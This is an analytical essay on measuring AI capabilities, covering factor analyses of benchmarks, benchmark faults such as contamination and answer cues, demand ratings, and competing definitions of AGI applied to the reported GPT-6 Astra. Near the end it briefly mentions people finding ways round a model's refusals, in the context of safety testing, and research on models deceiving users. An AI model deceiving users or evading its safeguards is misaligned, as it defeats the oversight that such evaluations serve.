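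*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors instead of one, which seemed to correspond to comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, which would be surprising if a single ability governed both. The paper cautions that the results of any factor analysis depend on which tasks it includes.

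Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-copies, leaving 591. On 12 tests, a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, compared with the 40% to 50% they give for people. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, though with diminishing returns. They left open whether the factor represented intelligence or achievement, which can differ, as when a well-taught pupil achieves more than a cleverer one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* later found a factor that accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks.

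Progress over time doesn't fully explain these results. When Krakauer compared each model's scores with those predicted by its release date, one factor still accounted for 77% of the variation on his five benchmarks, down from 90% before this adjustment. A model that scored higher than its release date predicted on one benchmark tended to do so on the others.

Model size also explains some of the correlation between scores. Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between scores on the 19 tasks, which fell to 0.48 after controlling for the number of parameters. It isn't clear that researchers should control for size. If bigger models do better because they have more general ability, removing the effect of size removes part of what the researchers are looking for. Neither Krakauer nor Kearns removed the effects of release date and size together, and neither could remove the effect of shared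 training data. Models that learned from many of the same web pages may do well on the same tests without having a common ability to reason.

Kearns's results also show how much the number of factors depends on assumptions about the scale. In a standard analysis, which assumes that scores rise in a straight line with ability, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared across tasks. Kearns proposed a model that used the S-shaped curve of item response theory and included size as a cause of ability. In that model, the largest factor accounted for 41%, and the other two for 36% and 14%. The curve, rather than the allowance for size, broke up the dominant factor, because a version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), although Kearns's thesis presents the change as a benefit of the new model. All three new factors still correlated with size.

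### What a common factor can show

Krakauer distinguishes *psychometric g*, the statistical pattern in a set of scores, from *psychological g*, a single capacity that causes the pattern. Finding the pattern does not show that the capacity exists. For example, ten models might each have two separate parts, one for mathematics and one for language, with better-funded developers building better versions of both. Mathematics and language scores would then rise together across the ten models, and a factor analysis would find one strong factor, even though no model had a single ability behind both scores.

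In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a cause of differences between individuals need not operate within any one of them. Researchers have to study individuals to learn what goes on inside them, which is easier with AI models than with people. They could train a model further on mathematics alone and see whether its legal reasoning improved, or disable the parts of a network that it uses for one task and see which other tasks suffered. In the imagined models with two separate parts, neither experiment on one ability would affect the other.

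The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number. It uses a curve like the one in item response theory, but treats each benchmark as a single large question with its own difficulty and discrimination. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can receive comparable scores, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks. The method assumes a single dimension of ability, so a smooth index is not evidence that ability has only one dimension.

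An index of AI capabilities can be a good summary of progress even if no single ability causes all the scores to rise. A price index is useful in the same way, because prices tend to rise together without a single common cause. The capability index will become less informative about any particular ability if models become more specialised. Its zero and the size of its units are conventions, so a model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80.

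### Faults in benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark designers support their claims. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks presented at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found weaknesses in almost all of them.

About 78% of the reviewed papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. When second reviewers checked 46 of the papers, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

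Many benchmark designers choose questions because they are easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model can do well on AIME questions and fail on similar problems with larger numbers. Even a fair sample of the competition's questions would therefore represent mathematics poorly.

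Another common fault is to test several abilities at once. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, such as a structured data file, which can itself be difficult for a model. A model that reasons correctly but misplaces a bracket may lose the mark. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting separately and letting the model try again.

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or answers. Suppose a model can solve half the questions of some kind, and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions on a test. It gets that fifth right, plus half of the rest, and scores 60% instead of 50%. Repeating the test won't reveal the problem, because the model will score about 60% every time. Contamination also violates measurement invariance between models, since a memorised question is much easier for the model that has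 seen it than for an equally able one that hasn't.

Private questions reduce this risk, but they don't help if the questions themselves are faulty. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) found that simple features of benchmark questions were enough to predict the answers. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, until investigators noticed that it stopped when the questioner's posture changed. A model could succeed in much the same way on a multiple-choice test if the longest option were usually the right one. The paper calls this a problem of *internal validity*, because something other than the ability under study may have produced the result, and treats internal validity as a prerequisite for construct validity.

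If a benchmark's answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%. A model that scores 99% has probably seen the key or makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote it. Score differences between the best models may therefore reflect errors in the key more than ability.

### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Zhou and colleagues approach these problems by rating what each question requires. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the social sciences, each with levels from 0 to "5 or above". One well-known question describes how Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, then asks where Sally will look. This question might rate level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Because there were too many questions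 to rate by hand on every scale, they had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and checked its ratings against people's.

The ratings showed that many benchmarks don't measure what their labels suggest. A civil service exam intended to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other abilities. Three benchmarks for reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty, so they couldn't distinguish among models whose abilities were above or below that range.

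Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models and gave each one an ability level for every demand, which is the level of that demand at which the model succeeds half the time. To keep other demands from distorting the result, they counted only questions on which no other demand was higher than the one being measured. Unlike a percentage score, these levels can be used to explain why a model fails a question. For example, if a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low.

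They also trained a program to predict from a question's demands whether a model would answer it correctly. They measured its success with a statistic called AUROC. If you pick at random one question the model answered correctly and one it got wrong, the AUROC is the chance that the program rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

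| Questions predicted | AUROC | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training the program | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| From entirely new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

A language model trained to predict success from the text of each question did as well as the demand ratings on familiar tasks (0.84) but worse on new ones (0.79), and its performance dropped sharply on new benchmarks. The demand ratings therefore seem to capture something that carries over from one test to another, which would be evidence of construct validity. The average benchmark score would not help predict success on individual questions, because it gives every question the same chance of success.

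Microsoft's project page, *ADeLe*, claims "approximately 88% accuracy" in predicting the performance of models such as GPT-4o. That matches the AUROC of 0.88 that Zhou and colleagues reported for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, but an AUROC isn't the percentage of correct predictions. The models tested are also old. Predictions for new benchmarks worsened most for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, partly because the collection had too few questions hard enough for them. Today's much stronger models would need even harder questions.

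Good predictions don't show that the 18 scales correspond to 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their dimensions predicted success nearly as well as the full set. They also describe the abilities they measure as lying on a ratio scale, which would mean that level 4 demands twice as much of an ability as level 2. Agreement between people and a language model on a question's level doesn't establish this ratio. However, unlike the results of factor analysis, a model's ability levels don't depend on which other models were tested, so adding a new model leaves the old scores unchanged.

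### Conditions for measurement

A definition of intelligence can support measurement if researchers can use it to build a test that meets these conditions:

- The definition names an attribute and states which tasks and circumstances it covers.
- A score can misrepresent the attribute, so researchers can discover mistakes in the test and correct them.
- Differences in the attribute cause differences in scores, and researchers have evidence against other causes, such as leaked answers, giveaway clues and awkward formats.
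- Repeated tests with fresh questions agree closely enough for the comparison someone wants to make.
- The questions relate to the attribute in the same way in every group compared, including people and AI systems.
- The scale justifies the claim, since a ranking doesn't show how large a difference is.
- The scores predict results on tasks that played no part in building the test.

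## How the definitions judge one system, and how to choose among them

The two executives who announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived did not offer a measurement of this kind. Their claims and the replies to them show how much a verdict on GPT-6 Astra depends on the definition someone uses.

### Who said what about Astra

Greg Brockman ended OpenAI's press briefing on 3 September by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026). He was less definite under questioning. Siegler (2026) quotes a report from the briefing in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that no contract depended on the term any longer and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Business Standard adds that OpenAI's launch materials did not claim AGI. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Brockman believed the model met the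 bar for AGI, a stronger claim than any it quotes from him.

Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI (Fortune, 2026). Huang also promised more chips (The Next Web, 2026, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*). He had already said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, so his view can't have depended on Astra's results.

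Brockman then shared Huang's post. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the AGI era was beginning, whether people dated it from "this model, the last one, or the next one". Nobody can test this claim by examining Astra, because it could still be true if Astra fell short of AGI.

*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast days before the launch. The article also quotes two Australian researchers. Toby Walsh expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, while Rebecca Johnson thought nobody had a stable enough definition to judge the matter.

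Marcus objected that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition, and called the announcement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He listed ten requirements for AGI and judged that Astra met one or two. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but did not say whether Astra had this ability.

### Thirteen verdicts

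The evidence about work comes mostly from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer; 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of realistic office tasks; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which consists of multi-step business procedures. These figures don't show whether Astra outperforms people, because OpenAI compared it with other models. Live Science reports that Astra ranked lower than its predecessor on GDPval-AA, an independent firm's version of OpenAI's GDPval test. Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* concluded that no single figure from the launch could settle whether Astra met the definition in OpenAI's Charter.

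In the table, "inferred" means that the verdict follows from the evidence in the row and does not come from a published source. The score threshold in the first row is hypothetical and shows how a purely operational definition would work.

| Definition | Requirement | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score threshold | At least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% with one harness, 62.7% with the other | Met or not met, depending on the harness (inferred) |
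| Three-party Turing test | Judges choose the machine as the human about as often as they choose the person | GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 passed with a persona prompt, but they are different models | Undetermined (inferred) |
| The *Nature* comment of February 2026 | Enough evidence from conversation, expert problem solving and similar achievements | The comment counted weaker models as generally intelligent | Met (inferred) |
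| Universal intelligence | Success across all computable environments, with no pass mark | Nobody can calculate the exact score | Undetermined (inferred) |
| Wang's definition | Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources | Astra learned unfamiliar games in few moves, with no limit on computing time between moves | Undetermined (inferred) |
| ARC Prize's definition | Ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as people do | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, in games with fixed rules | Undetermined, since ARC Prize made no claim |
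| "Competent AGI" in *Levels of AGI* | At least the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | OpenAI's results mostly compare Astra with other models | Undetermined (inferred) |
| *A Definition of AGI* | The full range of a well-educated adult's abilities | The published profiles stop at GPT-5, which scored 57% | Undetermined (inferred) |
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | 59.3% and 41.4% on two tests of office work | Undetermined, as Blick concluded |
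| Nilsson's employment test | Ability to do the jobs people ordinarily do, including dishwashing and roofing | Astra works through a computer | Not met (inferred) |
| High-level machine intelligence | Doing every task better and more cheaply than workers | About $340 per ARC-AGI-3 game, against about $18 for a person who finishes it | Not met (inferred) |
| Suleyman's test | Legally turning $100,000 into $1 million | OpenAI's launch results include no such trial | Undetermined (inferred) |
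| Marcus's ten requirements | Meeting all ten | One or two, by his own count | Not met, according to Marcus in Business Today |

Whether Astra meets the $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on also depends on how the threshold is read. Astra almost certainly fails if OpenAI must already have earned the money, but might pass if Astra only has to be able to earn it.

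Testing would settle some of the undetermined verdicts. Researchers could put Astra through a three-party Turing test in a few weeks, and could score it on the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. Testing cannot settle the verdict under the Charter's definition until someone decides which humans Astra must outperform and whether "most" refers to hours, wages or occupations. Universal intelligence has no pass mark, so even a perfect estimate of Astra's score would not show whether it is an AGI.

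It is easiest to show that a system doesn't meet a definition when the definition contains the word "every". One task that people do more cheaply is enough to show that Astra isn't high-level machine intelligence, even though it played the games in question more efficiently than people did. That verdict is correct but uninformative, because a system could fail this way and still transform most office work.

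The claim that AGI arrived *with* Astra is harder to support than the claim that Astra is an AGI, because it also requires that no earlier model was one. The *Nature* comment implies that general intelligence had arrived months earlier. In the table, only the hypothetical score threshold clearly separates Astra from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 38.3% when its harness preserved its reasoning.

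Live Science also reports that journalists received a draft of the announcement with a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which became 99.9% on publication. Two Stanford researchers attributed shifting figures like this to "benchmaxxing", or repeating a test under slightly different conditions to get the best score. In this case, OpenAI may just have reported the better of two results, since ARC Prize's results show that Astra scored 98.6% at its "max" reasoning setting and 99.9% at "high". The reasoning setting matters far less here than the harness.

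### A procedure for judging definitions

If the verdict depends on the definition, it would help to have a way of assessing definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a study from June 2026 by J. E. Aguilera Briones, proposes one called DAF-AGI. It assesses how well a definition would let independent evaluators reach a public verdict that interested parties can't easily manipulate. A low rating therefore doesn't mean that the definition misdescribes intelligence. Aguilera Briones rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

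- **Operationalisability:** competent evaluators can turn the definition into a test that a system could fail.
- **Generality:** the system must succeed across a range of domains fixed in advance, or on tasks for which nobody prepared it.
- **Explicitness about autonomy:** readers can tell whether the system must act on its own or may rely on prompts. A definition can get full marks either way, as long as the wording is clear.
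- **Reference standard:** evaluators know which people, or what fixed level, the system has to match.
- **Procedural stability:** anyone who revises the test records the change, applies it only to later results, and leaves the old scores interpretable.

He doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide the differences he wants to show. The last column of the table gives his verdicts on the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He used evidence from 2024 and 2025 and did not assess Astra.

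| Kind of definition and example | Operational | General | Autonomy | Standard | Stable | Does it certify the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance than people (a composite he wrote) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if people accept the choice of tasks |
| Economic (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undetermined |
| Levels of capability (*Levels of AGI*) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
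| Human abilities (*A Definition of AGI*) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

The claim could be confirmed only under the performance-based reading. He traces the disagreement to the phrase "well-educated adult". An AI system may outperform such an adult on selected tasks, but a comparison across the adult's whole range of abilities shows that the system can't store new long-term memories. The claim sounds impressive because mentioning a well-educated adult suggests the second, more demanding comparison, although the claim rests on the first.

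This diagnosis is convincing, but the study's design partly determines the result. Aguilera Briones wrote the claim, composed the performance-based definition from phrases that recur in the literature, chose the other definitions, and did all the scoring. It isn't surprising that a claim about performance on tasks meets a definition based on performance on tasks, or that a deliberately vague definition scores low. He acknowledges that nobody has checked whether independent raters would agree with him, and that his study establishes plausibility but not validity.

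Other raters could reasonably give the ARC-AGI-3 definition and *A Definition of AGI* "partial" for operationalisability, where he gave "high". By his rule, a definition is only partly operationalisable if it leaves open a detail that could change the verdict. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% suggest that the harness is such a detail for ARC-AGI-3. The choice of tests is another in *A Definition of AGI*.

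One of his verdicts is also out of date. He relied on the contest described in *ARC Prize 2025*, in which the best of 1,455 teams scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI reports 95.0% for Astra on the same benchmark. A low score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore no longer a reason to deny that Astra meets Chollet's definition, though the high score doesn't show that it does.

### Who sets and certifies the definition

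DAF-AGI has a separate audit that gives no ratings. The auditor records who wrote a definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the result, and who may revise the definition. Aguilera Briones insists that an interest in the verdict doesn't make a definition false. A company might describe its own product accurately, but its interest gives people more reason to check.

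The audit does not completely favour any party in the dispute over Astra. Huang sells the chips on which OpenAI trained the model, and he gave no definition that anyone else could apply. ARC Prize benefits when people use the benchmark it designs and the official tests it runs, although it publishes its methods and declined to make the claim that would have attracted the most attention. Marcus wrote the ten requirements against which he judged Astra, and according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, he had also named them in a bet. But anyone can dispute his list item by item, which isn't possible with a three-word post.

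The same questions apply to the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. The expert panel added in 2025 gave outsiders a say in certification, but the public still could not inspect the full agreement or appeal, and a better-worded definition would not have changed that.

### Values in the definition

Johnson objects that the Charter's phrase "economically valuable work" contains a value judgement, because what counts as valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that every definition of AGI contains such judgements. They call intelligence a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another. A doctor who calls a patient healthy describes the patient's body and also implies that its condition is good. Similarly, anyone who defines intelligent behaviour has to decide which behaviour is worth having.

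Morris and colleagues, for example, left physical tasks out of *Levels of AGI*, while Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, proposed that a machine should have to enter an average American home and make coffee. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that physical tasks are no harder to turn into tests than mental ones, so the omission reflects a judgment that mental tasks matter more. That judgment can affect which machines companies try to build as well as which ones they call intelligent.

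A verdict about AGI can be right or wrong even when the definition behind it reflects a value judgement. A government that defines poverty as an income below 60% of the median is making a value judgement about how far people may fall behind. Statisticians can then count the households below that line, and they can get the count wrong. Similarly, someone could define AGI as the ability to do jobs that accounted for 80% of American wages in 2025. The choice of percentage, the choice of country and the restriction to paid work reflect values, but whether a given system has that ability is a question of fact.

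Blili-Hamelin and colleagues need not disagree, because they don't regard values as a flaw in a definition. They want people to state those values openly and choose them through a more democratic process. Their argument counts most against someone who presents a definition as neutral, and much less against someone who says, "I care about wages, and here is what I measured."

But a value judgement fixes a quantity only if it is specific enough. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asks which humans, at what, and with which tools. People may also make further value judgements when they mark the results. Two evaluators may agree that a system must write acceptable legal advice but disagree about how much risk that advice may take. Researchers can check for such disagreement by having several people mark the same work and reporting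 how often they agree.

### One definition, several, or none

A single definition would not suit everyone, because a chip manufacturer, a labour ministry and a cognitive scientist want to know different things about AI. Adopting one would be the simplest response to the disagreement, and it would stop companies from choosing whichever definition their latest model satisfies and let researchers compare results over many years. Zoologists were able to narrow the meaning of "fish", but they wanted a classification for much the same purpose. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as art, over which competent people continue to disagree because the word also expresses approval. More test results won't end a disagreement of that kind. A standards body could impose a definition, but people who wanted a different one would still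 need a word for what they were interested in.

People could instead use different definitions for different purposes, with different names, as Carnap did with "probability". The danger is that people will switch definitions when they don't like the result. Forrester accuses Marcus of doing this. Marcus had helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, and Forrester complains that he then judged Astra by ten harder requirements, some of which seem closer to superintelligence. The accusation would be stronger if Astra were known to meet the earlier definition, but its score on that definition's ten abilities is unknown. Anyone can avoid the suspicion by publishing the definition, the test and the pass mark before the results come in.

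Altman's remark suggests a third possibility, which is to drop the term. Much useful work doesn't depend on it, such as research on whether models deceive their users or can help someone build a weapon. Claims would also be easier to check. "Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench" can be shown to be wrong, whereas Blick remarks that nobody can refute AGI as long as it is a feeling.

People would still ask whether machines can do whatever humans can, and they would need a word for it. "Human-level AI" and "superintelligence" raise the same questions about which humans and which tasks. "AGI" would also be hard to retire because the leading companies find it useful. Altman dismissed the term in the same week that Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, and OpenAI's Charter still uses it to define the company's mission.

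Using several definitions of "AGI" leads to much the same practical advice as dropping the term. An economist who writes "able to do 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025" has chosen a definition that suits the purpose and no longer needs the word "AGI". The term does little harm in a headline or a company's mission statement, as long as nobody bases a payment, a law or a scientific conclusion on it.

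### Contracts and forecasts

Aguilera Briones chose his criteria for public verdicts, and he expects them to carry different weight for other purposes, such as forecasting or giving early warning of a risk.

A contract needs a definition that leads both parties to the same answer even when they want opposite ones. It should name the version of the test, the harness, the number of attempts, the pass mark and the person who certifies the result. A clause that ended payments when a model reached "90% on ARC-AGI-3" would have led to a court case between Astra's owner and its investor, each with a genuine score from ARC Prize to support its side. For a contract, a crude threshold that both sides can check is better than one that captures intelligence well but can't be checked.

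Forecasters need a definition whose meaning will not change before the forecast comes due, and they want it to refer to something people will still care about. ARC-AGI-3 would have been a poor choice, because the best score rose from under 1% to nearly 100% within six months and the benchmark's designers then began planning harder tasks. Aguilera Briones mentions that some forecasters prefer the threshold of automating more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025. The fixed year keeps the target from moving as jobs disappear and new ones emerge. These forecasters ask whether automation is feasible, not whether employers have adopted it, so laws and customs don't affect the answer. But this makes the forecast harder to check, since the clearest proof that a machine can do a job is an employer using it to do that job.

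### Early warnings and scientific explanation

An early warning is useful only if it comes before the harm, so it has to rely on incomplete evidence. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a probability p that its new model can do something dangerous. A missed danger would cost M and a false alarm would cost F. The laboratory should raise the alarm when the expected cost of silence exceeds that of a false alarm:

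p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the laboratory should act at any probability above 1 in 50, or 2%. In a contract, a wrong verdict in either direction moves roughly the same sum from one party to the other, so the two errors are about equally bad and the threshold is 50%. At a probability of 30%, it would therefore be reasonable to raise the alarm but not to end the payments, even if the warning and the contract concerned the same ability.

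A warning should also concern a specific ability, because a model can be dangerous without being general. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity under its own safety framework and restricted the model's most advanced uses without deciding whether it was an AGI. OpenAI switched off the usual safeguards when testing whether Astra could build exploits, which is the right approach for a warning because someone may find a way round a model's refusals.

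Scientists who want to explain how a system succeeds need a definition that picks out a cause of its behaviour. They want to know whether Astra learned the rules of each game by a method that also works elsewhere, or relied on habits from training on similar games. Either could produce a score of 99.9%. Researchers can also start with a rough definition and change it after an experiment, as psychologists did with implicit memory. In science, people often discover through such changes that one word had covered two different abilities, though the same changes would be unacceptable in a contract and would make an old forecast impossible to score.
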